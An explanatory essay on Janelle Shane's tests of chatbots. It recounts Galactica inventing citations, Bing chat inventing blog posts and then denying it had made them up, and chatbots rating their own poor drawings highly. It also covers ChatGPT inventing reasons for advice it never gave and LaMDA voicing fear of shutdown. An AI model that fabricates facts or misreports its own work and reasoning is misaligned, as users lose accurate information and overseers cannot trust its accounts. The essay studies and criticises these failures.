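# Janelle Shane on ChatGPT and other chatbots that state falsehoods with confidence

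## Shane's claim that chatbots predict text

Janelle Shane is an optics researcher and the author of the book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019). She writes AI Weirdness, a blog of small and often comic experiments with artificial intelligence. Since 2022, many have dealt with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that a company has set up to write the assistant's side of a conversation. Shane holds that chatbots produce likely text, and that readers should not mistake their confident answers for knowledge. The usual term in the field for a made-up statement presented as fact is "hallucination". Shane has called it a "fabrication", which doesn't suggest that the program saw something.

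Shane earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of California, San Diego. UC San Diego's *When Artificial Intelligence is Funny* (2017) reports that Shane worked on lasers by day and experimented as a hobby with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. Shane began blogging about them in 2016, according to *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, a 2025 Scientific American interview. A list of machine-generated recipes, with ingredients including shredded bourbon and chopped water, had intrigued Shane enough to try the same thing on a laptop.

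The recipe network started from scratch, with no English vocabulary. Shane trained a later one on about 7,700 paint colors from the Sherwin-Williams catalog, and its names for new colors progressed during training from Caae Brae to Conk Green to Navel Tan. Shane later recalled that these early networks mostly couldn't produce sentences. By autumn 2022 the leading text generators were far too large for Shane to train further on a list of examples, and the experiments largely consisted of typing something into a company's model and looking at the output.

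The chatbots' fluency changed what there was to study, because it made mistakes harder to notice. An error like "chopped water" is obvious, but a smooth paragraph with a wrong fact in it reads just like one with the right fact. Shane told Scientific American that people trust these systems partly because the text is so coherent. Shane also thought that the kinds of mistake had stayed the same since the beginning.

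### From text prediction to a chatbot

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist whose explanation Willison (2023) reposted, gives the example of the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". A language model may well continue it with "Neil Armstrong", which looks like an answer to a question about the Moon. According to Shanahan, the user is really asking which words are most likely to follow these, given how words are distributed across a vast body of public text.

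A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of them, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose.

The probabilities come from training. The developers run the model over a huge store of existing text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90 percent and about 4.6 for 1 percent. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. The penalty therefore depends on what somebody wrote, regardless of whether it was right. For the Moon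 landing this makes little difference, because most people who write about it get the name right.

Predicting text does not by itself make a model answer questions. A question on a web page may be followed by an answer, or by another question if the page is an exam paper. To make a chatbot, a company has to make the text the model is continuing look like a page where a helpful reply comes next. Shane told the radio host Kai Ryssdal in March 2023, in Marketplace's *With modern chatbots, AI weirdness reaches new heights*, that modern chatbots are "all trained to imitate internet text", and that the companies selling them try to get them to predict a web page containing a dialogue between a user and a helpful chatbot.

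In the simplest case, the company writes a few lines of introduction, which Shane calls "stage-setting", and places the user's message after them. The model continues this text with the assistant's reply, and the software stops it there. The software then adds the user's next message to the transcript, and the model continues the whole thing again. Companies also train their models further to make the replies they want more likely. Shane (2023), in *Botober 2023*, complained that this tweaking had made chatbots generic. She wrote that a request for a Halloween drawing prompt tended to produce a spooky graveyard.

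On this account, the helpful assistant is a character in a script. Shane wrote that Bing chat, Microsoft's chatbot with web search, was "only playing the role" of a search engine. If that is right, a different script should produce a different character just as readily, and Shane had already tried this in 2022.

### Interview with a squirrel

Shane was responding to a Washington Post story of June 11, 2022, which reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had come to believe that the company's LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could feel. LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, was Google's system for building chatbots. Language Log's *Sentient AI* (2022) reproduces part of the story, in which Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel replied that the company had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty of evidence against it. Google placed Lemoine on leave for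 breaching confidentiality.

Lemoine based his case largely on a conversation with LaMDA. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) presents the interview, from March 2022, in which LaMDA's replies describe joy, loneliness, daily meditation and a deep fear of being turned off.

Shane responded on Twitter the next day, June 12, with a "stunning transcript" that she said proved GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, might secretly be a squirrel. Smith (2022) reproduced the post in *Findings #10*. Shane then published five such transcripts in a blog post, *Interview with a squirrel*. For each one, she wrote a one-sentence introduction and all of the reporter's lines. GPT-3 generated the rest, which Shane left unedited. In the first introduction, she announces an interview with an advanced AI named GPT-3 "who is secretly a squirrel".

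From there the squirrel describes days of running, jumping and eating, and invites anyone who doubts it to come and see. In the second transcript GPT-3 is a tyrannosaur that loves to make people fear it. The reporter again brings up the doubters, and the answer is again that they should come and see. (Asked about an alleged incident last week, the tyrannosaur knows nothing.)

The third character is an AI that once piloted a vacuum cleaner. Shane's reporter invents an embarrassing episode in which the AI was driving a car and mistook a crack in the pavement for a cliff. In GPT-3's continuation, the AI accepts the episode but gives a flattering version in which it identified the crack and avoided it. The reporter objects that the car could have driven straight over the crack, and that the AI instead sent a whole fleet of trucks down tiny neighborhood streets. The AI defends the decision by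 saying that cracks can be dangerous. GPT-3 thus generated an explanation and a defense of events that never happened.

The fourth is a sentient Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions with messages on a small floating prism. The ball says it is quite comfortable in there. The reporter, who has not mentioned AI taking over anything, asks for an example of a complicated message. GPT-3 gives a question about whether AI would surpass human intelligence, which the ball had to answer carefully so that nobody would think it was trying to take over the world.

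The Chicago River comes last. The reporter points out that computers are much younger than the river, and GPT-3 has the river reply that researchers at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign created it. This is false of GPT-3, though it would be a plausible answer from a computer in Illinois. The river later says that it exists in a virtual world and that it enjoys the green dye on St. Patrick's Day.

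In the same post, Shane raised the objection that these are leading questions, since Shane first wrote that GPT-3 was a squirrel and then asked it what being a squirrel was like. Shane did not dispute this, but answered that interviews with a supposedly conscious AI also use leading questions, and that the online text in GPT-3's training would have included many examples of how people expect a conscious AI to talk.

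Lemoine's transcript fits that answer rather well. It opens with LaMDA introducing itself as knowledgeable, friendly and always helpful before either human speaks, which looks like the kind of stage-setting Shane describes. A few lines later, Lemoine says he is "generally assuming" that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether this is true. LaMDA replies, "Absolutely". The question LaMDA received may have been worded slightly differently, because Lemoine edited some of the human lines for readability, though none of LaMDA's.

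Lemoine's questions were less leading in other parts of the interview. LaMDA's fear of being turned off came up when Lemoine asked only what sorts of things it was afraid of. Here Shane has to rely on the point about training text. Stories about machines that fear being turned off are common, so a likely continuation can draw on them unprompted, much as the Magic 8 Ball's lines drew on stories of AI takeover. Shane made the same argument to Ryssdal about a conversation in which Bing chat had professed love to the New York Times writer Kevin Roose. Ryssdal asked whether it was like leading the witness, and Shane said "Exactly." In Shane's view, the longer such a dialogue runs, and the more the user asks about feelings, the more likely it is to turn into familiar science fiction.

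Shane's squirrel was GPT-3 and Lemoine's claim was about LaMDA, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought her point applied to LaMDA too. In *Alright, so here are my comments…*, he wrote that LaMDA clearly was not reflecting on its inner experience, because a different prompt would get it to report a completely different one. Lemoine's own transcript somewhat resembles the squirrel interview. In it, LaMDA lists time with friends and family among its pleasures, and Lemoine remarks that it has often described doing things it cannot have done, such as being in a classroom.

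### What the squirrel shows about inner life

Shane wanted to rebut the argument that a chatbot must be a sentient AI because it can describe being one. A single transcript of GPT-3 describing life as a squirrel is enough to show that a model can fluently describe, in the first person, being something it is not. Five transcripts would be too few to estimate how often GPT-3 does this, but her argument doesn't depend on the frequency.

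A description is evidence of an inner life only to the extent that a system with an inner life is more likely to produce it than a system without one. If a language model will produce the description on cue in either case, the two are about equally likely to produce it, and the description should barely change one's opinion.

A ratio of 1 is not evidence against an inner life either, so the squirrel interviews do not prove that LaMDA or GPT-3 lacked one. People know that GPT-3 is not a squirrel because they know from other sources what squirrels are, but no such independent check is available for consciousness. Kate Darling, who discussed the squirrel interview in Science Focus' *If a chatbot became sentient we'd need to care for it*, made Shane's point when she asked whether a system is sentient because it can describe being sentient. She also stated that LaMDA does not have experiences,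 which may be true, but the squirrel interview is not evidence for it. Evidence would have to come from somewhere other than the system's own account of itself, perhaps from its internal workings. Lemoine told LaMDA during their interview that some of its billions of internal numbers might correspond to feelings, and that nobody knew how to find them.

A chatbot's denials should be treated with the same caution as its claims. When Shane tried to repeat the experiment with ChatGPT, OpenAI's rules discouraged it from pretending to be a squirrel, according to Marketplace. The change came from how OpenAI had set it up, and a chatbot set up to deny having feelings would deny them whether or not it had any.

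### "Sound correct rather than be correct"

Shane extended the argument from inner lives to facts in general. In the December 2022 post *Apparently I am a robot*, Shane wrote that AI-generated text has a well-known tendency to make things up with confidence because its goal is to "sound correct rather than be correct".

The post is about telling machine text from human text. Shane ran a passage from the 2019 book through a detector that OpenAI had released for its model GPT-2. The detector rated the opening 92.99 percent likely to be fake. With a couple more sentences the figure fell to 47.94 percent, and with a longer extract it rose to 98.72 percent. A human had written the whole passage, so the surface features the detector picked up were a poor guide to its origin. Shane had once suggested using the detector to catch cheating, and withdrew the suggestion. In the sentence about sounding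 correct, Shane makes a similar complaint about using the surface of text as a guide to truth.

Shane made clear to Scientific American in 2025 that "goal" here is shorthand for what training rewards. Under her claim, a text predictor will still be right where the likely words are also true, as with Neil Armstrong. Errors should appear where the likely words are false. In the same interview, Shane gave the example of a giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in 2023. Image-labeling programs described its coat as spotted because giraffes nearly always have spots.

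This suggests testing a chatbot with questions where the tester knows the answer and a plausible guess would be wrong. In the autumn of 2023 Shane asked GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to list old drawing prompts from AI Weirdness. Shane wanted new prompts, and reasoned that a repository of knowledge would have returned copies of the old ones. The request worked because GPT-4 did not return copies.

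Shane's other experiments with chatbots and their relatives put the same idea to work:

- November 2022: Shane puts scientific questions to Galactica, Meta's language model for science, in the version called galactica-base.
- Early 2023: Shane asks Bing chat about the contents of AI Weirdness.
- Spring 2023: Shane, in *ASCII art by chatbot*, has ChatGPT (the March 14, 2023 version), Bing chat (running GPT-4) and Google's Bard make pictures out of keyboard characters and rate the results.
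- Spring 2023: Shane, in *What does this say?*, repeats the test with lettering, where there is less room for taste.
- By August 2025: Shane, in *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, asks ChatGPT to account for things it never did.

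## Made-up facts in Galactica and Bing chat

Shane is an optics researcher and writes the blog AI Weirdness, so she could check answers about lasers and about her blog. Some of the prompts ask about things that do not exist, so nearly any specific detail in the answer must be made up.

### Galactica

Galactica's training data included 48 million scientific papers, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Meta promoted the model for summarizing academic literature, solving math problems and writing scientific code. It took the public demo down after three days, on November 17, 2022, following an outcry over false and sometimes offensive output.

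Shane missed the demo. The experiments she published on AI Weirdness used galactica-base, a smaller version that Meta had released openly and the company Hugging Face hosted. She counted two larger sizes, so she couldn't be sure that hers was as good as the demo's, though other people's results looked much the same to her.

Most of the prompts were unfinished sentences. One was "The number of giraffes that have flown on a lunar mission is currently", and Galactica continued with 28, of which 15 had flown on the Moon and 13 on Mars. Its next sentence divided the same 28 giraffes into 17 and 11. Galactica put the record output of a laser made of cotton balls at 1.39 watts, 14 percent more than one made of aluminum balls. It described the largest working nuclear reactor made of cheese as a 160-megawatt unit in France. It listed leg ulcers and nerve pain among the uses of Bigfoot's toenail clippings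 that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved.

Some of these prompts are harder for a text predictor to complete truthfully than others. The giraffe sentence could have ended with "zero", but the reactor sentence starts from the false premise that a cheese reactor exists, so it has no natural ending that is true.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained when the demo closed that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it", and other defenders called leading questions misuse. Shane replied that anyone searching with Galactica has to tell it what to look for, and that it is a problem if Galactica then finds the thing whether or not it exists. This seems right to me about ordinary searching, since people often half-remember a paper or result that turns out not to exist.

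Shane also tried questions that a researcher might plausibly ask. Galactica gave the maximum power of a room-temperature microwave laser as about 11 watts, which Shane marked as roughly a billion times too high. It named a plastic sphere three micrometers across as the largest object ever levitated with single-beam laser tweezers (a focused beam that holds small things in place), though laboratories routinely levitate objects of that size. It also listed 17 flybys of Pluto by the New Horizons spacecraft, including one at 3.4 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. New Horizons has flown past Pluto once, and Pluto never comes closer to the Sun than about 30 times the Earth's distance.

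Shane then asked Galactica for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion. It supplied a 1939 reference and a book called *A History of the Laser*. The book does not exist, and nobody had invented the laser by 1939. Shane believes no such fusion demonstration has taken place, so this prompt also had a false premise and is weaker evidence of how Galactica handled ordinary requests for references.

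Other researchers ran the same kind of test that month and described it in The Conversation. When they asked Galactica to explain concepts from their own fields, it used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for example by mixing up related algorithms. They pointed out that an explanation is of little use if only an expert can tell whether it is correct.

A year later Ross Taylor, one of Galactica's co-authors, gave an account of the launch that Willison (2023) reposted. Taylor conceded that an overstretched team of eight had released a demo of a base model "without checks", and that they "should have known better". (A base model has been trained only to predict text. The "base" in galactica-base refers to size.) But Taylor also said that the demo had carried four disclaimers about hallucinations, and that the team had hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask, but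 journalists had "queried it outside its domain".

That last complaint is fair for the cheese reactor, but lasers and Pluto are well within the domain of a model for science. The disclaimers also don't fully address Shane's criticism that Meta had promoted Galactica as a model that worked. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. Shane's results are compatible with this, since she said Galactica shared the flaws of other language models but didn't compare how often each model showed them.

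### Bing chat on the subject of AI Weirdness

Galactica could answer only from what it had learned in training. Bing chat, which Shane tried in early 2023 and described as powered by ChatGPT, could also draw on web search results. The answers to Shane's questions were on a public blog.

Shane first asked for examples of AI Weirdness posts. Bing chat described real posts, with mostly real examples, but added a paint color called "Literally Grab" and a pickup line about a camera, neither of which had appeared on the blog. Shane then asked for more of the blog's paint colors and marked the ten it listed.

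| Color | Bing chat's description | On the blog? | Description correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sindis Poop | reddish-brown | yes | no |
| Grass Bat | greenish-gray | yes | no |
| Stoner Blue | light blue | yes | no |
| Rose Colon | pinkish | yes | yes |
| Burble Simp | purple | yes | no |
| Gray Pubic | gray | yes | no |
| Flamingo Dream | bright pink | no | – |
| Dull Lavender | pale purple | no | – |
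| Cummy White | white | no | – |
| Sore Af Green | green | no | – |

Six of the ten names were real, but only one of those had the right color. Most of the descriptions look like guesses based on the names. Such guesses would work for a hardware store's catalog, but Shane's neural network often gave colors names that didn't match. Even the correct entry may have been a guess, because its name includes "rose," which suggests pink.

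Shane told Bing chat that "Dull Lavender" had never appeared on the blog. Bing chat apologized for the mistake and then repeated it. It said that, according to the search results, a neural network had generated the color using HSV, a way of encoding colors by hue, saturation and value. It added two more names from the same network, "Light of Blast" and "Green Teal Steel". Shane had once used a neural network to generate paint colors with HSV, but it had produced none of the three names.

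Bing chat had mentioned an AI Weirdness post about the television series Battlestar Galactica. Shane replied that no such post existed and asked whether Bing chat had made it up or found it on another blog. Bing chat searched for "Battlestar Galactica AI Weirdness", then denied making anything up. It said that the post came from Shane's newsletter, which was separate from the blog, and that Shane had used GPT-3 there to write an episode summary, with "hilarious and nonsensical" results.

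Shane does have a newsletter, but it is her blog sent out by email. She asked for an excerpt from the summary, and Bing chat supplied four paragraphs of coherent plot summary in which Gaius Baltar dreams of a picnic and escapes from a cell, among other things. It also gave a link as a reference, which led to Shane's post about Meta's Galactica, a knowledge base "that makes stuff up" according to the post's title. The search had probably matched the word "Galactica", and the model then attached the link to a story that was not on the page.

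When Shane asked about the Galactica post directly, Bing chat correctly reported that the post criticized Meta for presenting an unreliable model as a source of scientific information. But it gave a flying fish and a planet made of cheese as examples, and neither was in the post. When Shane asked how she had got Galactica to talk about the cheese planet, Bing chat invented a prompt and a name for the planet, "Cheesia". It also made up the content of a post on how to persuade a large AI, listing five methods with sample wording. When Shane told it that none of them were in the post, it ended the conversation.

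This behavior is why Shane said Bing chat was "only playing the role" of a search engine. Search engines normally return results, so in her view the model writes some. When a user objects, the transcript starts to resemble an internet argument, where people who get a fact wrong tend to insist they are right and cite more supporting data.

The reading fits the Battlestar exchange well, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen next, because people on the internet also apologize or leave, and Bing chat did both. It also explains why search results alone did not fix the problem. The results give the model relevant text to continue from, but the model can still add something that isn't in them.

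Shane thought it outrageous that companies were marketing these chatbots as search engines. She noted that people were already asking authors and librarians for references that did not exist.

### Tic-tac-toe and a giraffe without spots

Anyone who knows the rules of tic-tac-toe can check ChatGPT's claims about it. Shane described games on AI Weirdness in which ChatGPT lost every time while explaining its strategy at length, though she didn't say which version she used. When Shane opened in the center, ChatGPT correctly recommended a reply in the corner, but then drew a board with a single O in the center and no X. In another exchange, X needed only one more square to complete the middle row, and that square was free, but ChatGPT stated that X could not win. Shane thought this was partly because ChatGPT couldn't keep track of the moves already made.

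Shane used the spotless giraffe as a similar test for programs that answer questions about pictures. AI Weirdness' *AI vs a giraffe with no spots* describes trials in August 2023 with two of them, MMICL and InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP once described the plain brown coat as rare, which was nearly right, but never did so again. One later answer said the giraffe was wearing a coat. When asked whether the giraffe was "striped, spotted, or plain", InstructBLIP chose striped, but it chose spotted when that option was listed first.

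Shane then asked the same questions about an ordinary spotted giraffe and got the same range of answers. This comparison makes the test more informative than most of the others, because it suggests that the coat in the photograph had little effect on the answers. It also complicates Shane's explanation that such models give the most likely answer. Spots are the likely answer for a giraffe, but InstructBLIP called both animals striped. Shane described the experiment as "entirely unscientific" and admitted to concentrating on the models' worst answers.

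### Larger tests of chatbots with search

None of these experiments gives an error rate. Shane was the only tester, used no fixed set of questions and published only a selection of transcripts. She wrote that she had not cherry-picked the Bing examples and didn't think any reply was free of made-up facts, but she did not report how many replies she received. Her blog is an unusually hard subject because it is full of odd details that are hard to guess correctly. The companies have since replaced the products.

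The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a similar but much larger test, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot (formerly Bing chat). Their journalists marked 2,709 of the answers.

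The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The rate was 76 percent for Gemini, 37 for Copilot, 36 for ChatGPT and 30 for Perplexity. The most common problem was sourcing, which was significantly flawed in 31 percent of all answers. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20 percent of all answers, and the rates for the four assistants ranged from 18 to 22 percent.

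The title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), applies "misrepresent" to the full 45 percent. That is too strong, because an answer with correct facts but no usable link could count as a significant problem. The accuracy figure is closer to what Shane was testing, though it also includes facts that were merely out of date. Copilot, for example, named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

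Several of the sourcing errors are much like the Battlestar link. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced links to pages that did not exist, some of them apparently on the broadcasters' own sites. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but do not support it. Of 1,053 answers containing direct quotations, 12 percent had significant problems with the quotations. Perplexity's answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham included three quotations. Two appeared to be made up, and the third had altered wording.

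The questions included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made the sourcing figures worse. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the request only in its wording, by writing "according to" the broadcaster and then linking to something else or to nothing. People who don't make such a request might see less of this.

The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024, so its own results can be roughly compared. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31 to 25 percent. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the actual improvement may have been larger.

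The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the study on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Newer evidence comes from smaller tests with different questions.

In one of them, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, used false premises much as Shane had. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the two put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the error. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that the chatbots mostly debunked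 the falsehoods. They did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

A year earlier, NewsGuard had found false information in one in three answers from ten popular chatbots, according to *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025). The two tests differ too much to measure a trend, but the 2026 result shows that current chatbots can reject a false premise, at least when it concerns a prominent news story. False premises about more mundane subjects may be harder to reject. When the British consumer group Which? slipped a wrong £25,000 allowance into a question about personal finance, two AI tools failed to correct it and gave advice that could have led someone to break tax rules, TechRound reported.

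The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested whether chatbots give the same answer on different days, which a single transcript cannot show. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were also inconsistent, so a user who got a right answer once could later get a wrong answer to the same question.

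## Chatbots rating their own drawings and apologizing for things they never did

Few readers could have caught Bing chat inventing paint colors, because few know Shane's blog as well as she does. Shane also tested chatbots' self-reports, meaning what they say about their own output, reasons, past conduct or nature, in two situations where the claims are easier to check. Anyone can compare a chatbot's praise of its own drawing with the drawing itself. A user who accuses a chatbot of something that never happened knows that any explanation it gives is made up.

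A chatbot that does well on factual questions might still describe its own work and actions inaccurately. Plenty of training text describes lasers and Pluto, but none of it describes the picture a chatbot produced a moment ago or explains why it gave a particular piece of advice. To report on itself accurately, the chatbot would have to draw on the conversation so far or on something inside the model.

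### Ratings for ASCII art

In the spring of 2023, Shane asked ChatGPT, Bing chat and Bard for "amazing" or "incredible" ASCII art, pictures made of keyboard characters, and asked them to rate the results. AI Weirdness shows each chatbot's attempt at a running unicorn. ChatGPT rated its unicorn 9 out of 10 and praised the flowing lines, though Shane thought it looked like an elongated chickpea. Bing chat gave a 7 to its drawing, which looked like a cross between a rabbit and a bishop, and Bard gave a 10 to a pill-shaped heap.

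Shane never saw a rating below 7, and asking for a change usually raised the rating. ChatGPT had given another unicorn 8, and when Shane asked for a much longer horn, it put the same figure on a tall, skinny tripod and gave it 9. Its Olympic long jumper, a pole with a triangle beside it, started at 9. When Shane asked for clearer fingers, ChatGPT added one diagonal line and raised the rating to 9.5. A rating fell after a revision only if it was already 10, in which case it dropped to 9.5.

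Shane concluded that the chatbots based their ratings on how ratings usually sound. Her wording probably encouraged good reviews, since she asked for amazing art. But the reviews also praised specific features, such as a unicorn's "well-represented" legs, that Shane could not find in the drawings.

### "SIP", "lies" and "HELLO"

Shane then tried lettering, with plainer prompts. AI Weirdness reports that she asked ChatGPT for ASCII art of the word "lies" and a rating of its accuracy. The characters clearly spelled "SIP". ChatGPT called the art fairly accurate and recognizable as "lies", but said the alignment could be improved. When Shane asked what the art said, ChatGPT answered "lies". She asked whether it said "SIP" instead. ChatGPT denied this and said that a combination of characters represented each letter of "lies".

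ChatGPT might have processed the characters in some strange way that made it read them as "lies", much as image-recognition software once identified a specially patterned turtle as a gun. Or it might have been repeating a word from earlier in the conversation. To find out which, Shane started a new chat, where the model could not see the earlier conversation, and pasted in the same art, saying someone had sent it to her. If the shapes were the cause, ChatGPT should have read them as "lies" again, but it read them as "HELLO".

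The new chat works as a control because it has the same art without the history. The answer changed, which suggests that "lies" had come from the history. A person who has just written a word will normally repeat it when asked what it says, and a text predictor trained on human conversations will tend to do the same. Shane thinks that without the history, ChatGPT fell back on a common answer. Bard read the same art as "Google" and explained which shapes formed the letters.

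Shane reports only one reading in each condition, and a chatbot's answers vary between runs, so the change could have been due to chance. But she got the same pattern in April 2024, when ChatGPT's drawing of "BLUFF" came out as "BLLk". ChatGPT read it as "BLUFF" in the same chat and as "ERROR" in a new one.

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor check, because the second answer continues from the first. In much the same way, Bing chat defended blog posts that Shane had never written.

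Bard and Bing chat did no better with lettering. Bard's version of the word "accuracy" looked vaguely like a cow. Shane suspects that the training data included output from Cowsay, a program that prints cows made of characters. Bard rated its drawing 8 out of 10 and especially praised the "A" and the "C". When Bing chat's interface stripped the line breaks out of some pasted art, Bing chat read the resulting jumble of underscores and slashes as "BING".

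Models of that period may still have been able to make out something in ASCII art. Bayani (2023), in *Testing the Depth of ChatGPT's Comprehension via Cross-Modal Tasks Based on ASCII-Art*, cites an earlier test in which people identified 94 percent of 50 drawings and ChatGPT identified 8 percent. Even the 8 percent might have come from memory, since the drawings had been on a public website for years. Bayani therefore tested GPT-3.5 on randomly generated diagrams of boxes. The model saw one diagram and had to pick which of three others matched it after a change such as a shift, a quarter-turn or the addition of stray characters. Bayani concludes in the subtitle that the model's abilities were "Not Totally Lacking". Some skill at matching boxes wouldn't make the ratings reliable, but it does make Shane's statement that they owed nothing to any ability to judge art a little too sweeping.

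### Pictures that ChatGPT never saw

Shane also had ChatGPT draw in SVG, a format that uses code to specify a picture's shapes and colors. She ran these trials in 2023 and didn't name the ChatGPT version. ChatGPT described its "tears of joy" emoji as a yellow face with teardrops, but its code produced two pink circles with a red diamond between them. According to AI Weirdness, it also described another drawing as a pink pony with a blue mane, wings and a star on its flank, but the result was a pink circle with staring eyes, giant lips and four chins.

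In April 2024 Shane asked ChatGPT for Magic Eye pictures, in which a hidden 3D image emerges when the viewer's eyes defocus. ChatGPT sent a written description to DALL-E 3, a separate image generator, which returned a picture of a plainly visible dolphin. ChatGPT then told Shane to relax her vision and look for the hidden dolphin. AI Weirdness' *Hidden 3D Pictures* explains that ChatGPT ran no image recognition on the picture, so it would have written the same caption whatever DALL-E 3 had drawn.

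Google's Gemini, the successor to Bard, could describe images. But when Shane asked it to describe the doves it had just generated, it declined, saying this would give away the puzzle. She uploaded one of them in a new chat, and Gemini described an ordinary dove and suggested several species. Shane's theory is that Gemini used image recognition only when a user uploaded a picture. If so, it could have checked its drawings in the first conversation but didn't because she hadn't uploaded one.

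The drawings have improved a lot since then. Willison (2026), a programmer who asks new models for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle, tried Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in July. Willison judged the bicycle to be the correct shape and the pelican blocky but recognizable. A chatbot that rated all its own drawings 8 out of 10 would be right more often as they improved, but its ratings would still be useless for picking out the bad ones.

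### Confidence before and after a task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, measured whether chatbots lower their estimates after doing badly. In one of their studies, 164 people played a game like Pictionary, guessing what 20 quick sketches showed. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played it 30 times in May and June 2024. All of them estimated their scores before and after the main round, in which nobody told them whether their guesses were right. The averages, out of 20, were:

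| | Estimate before | Correct guesses | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |

People's estimates became slightly more accurate, while both chatbots' estimates became less accurate. In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash compares Gemini to a friend who "swears they're great at pool but never makes a shot". Gemini got fewer than one of the 20 sketches right and then estimated that it had got more than 14.

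This looks a lot like the unicorn ratings, but the study also found that ChatGPT's confidence ratings for individual sketches helped separate its right guesses from its wrong ones, even though its estimate of its total was much too high. Shane's tests could not have shown this. In a random pairing of one correct and one wrong guess by ChatGPT, the correct guess had the higher confidence rating about 76 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for people was 79 percent, and chance would give 50 percent. When calculated for each player separately, the gap was wider, at 77 percent for ChatGPT and 83 percent for people.

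Some estimated totals were accurate too. In March 2024 Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted the winners of nine Oscars 15 times. It estimated that it would get 6.13 right on average, which matched its actual average.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released up to 2025. Across all questions, the models' average confidence was 88 percent, while 79 percent of their answers were correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people.

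One test asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess would be within a given number of years of the actual age. Actuarial tables supply the true probability. Six ordinary chat models gave an average probability of 66.5 percent, when the true figure was 52.8 percent. Five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave 53.5 percent, when the true figure was 54.2 percent. The reasoning models could evidently give useful estimates of their own uncertainty, at least on this task.

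### Apologies for a giraffe and some radishes

Shane had noticed that people, including journalists, ask chatbots to explain their actions and take the answers seriously. In the post on apologies, published by August 2025, she opened new chats with no history and complained to ChatGPT about advice it had never given. She did not say which version of the model she used.

Shane first falsely told ChatGPT that it had urged her startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. She said the giraffe was now spending its time stripping the campus trees of leaves, and the board wanted an explanation. ChatGPT apologized for having relied on "charisma, universal appeal, and a commanding physical presence" and overlooked things like opposable thumbs. In another chat, it apologized for advising her to trade a cow for three beans and said the error might have come from a bias toward stories in which bad deals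 turn out well. It also took the blame for releasing tyrannosaurs in Central Park and said a fleet of robotic ducks was already leading them out.

ChatGPT may have been playing along with a joke, since its replies were written as jokes, so Shane also tried a dull complaint, that it had told her to plant her radishes too late in the season. AI Weirdness reports that ChatGPT apologized for this too. It said it had given generic timing better suited to crops such as tomatoes and beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future.

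The radish apology is the most useful example because a real gardener might get one just like it. Taking the user's word for an earlier conversation is forgivable, since ChatGPT had no record to consult. Its explanation is harder to excuse because ChatGPT took a reasonable guess at how a chatbot might give bad advice about radishes and presented it as its own reasoning in a conversation that never took place. Shane's GPT-3 character that defended driving around a crack in the pavement had done the same in 2022.

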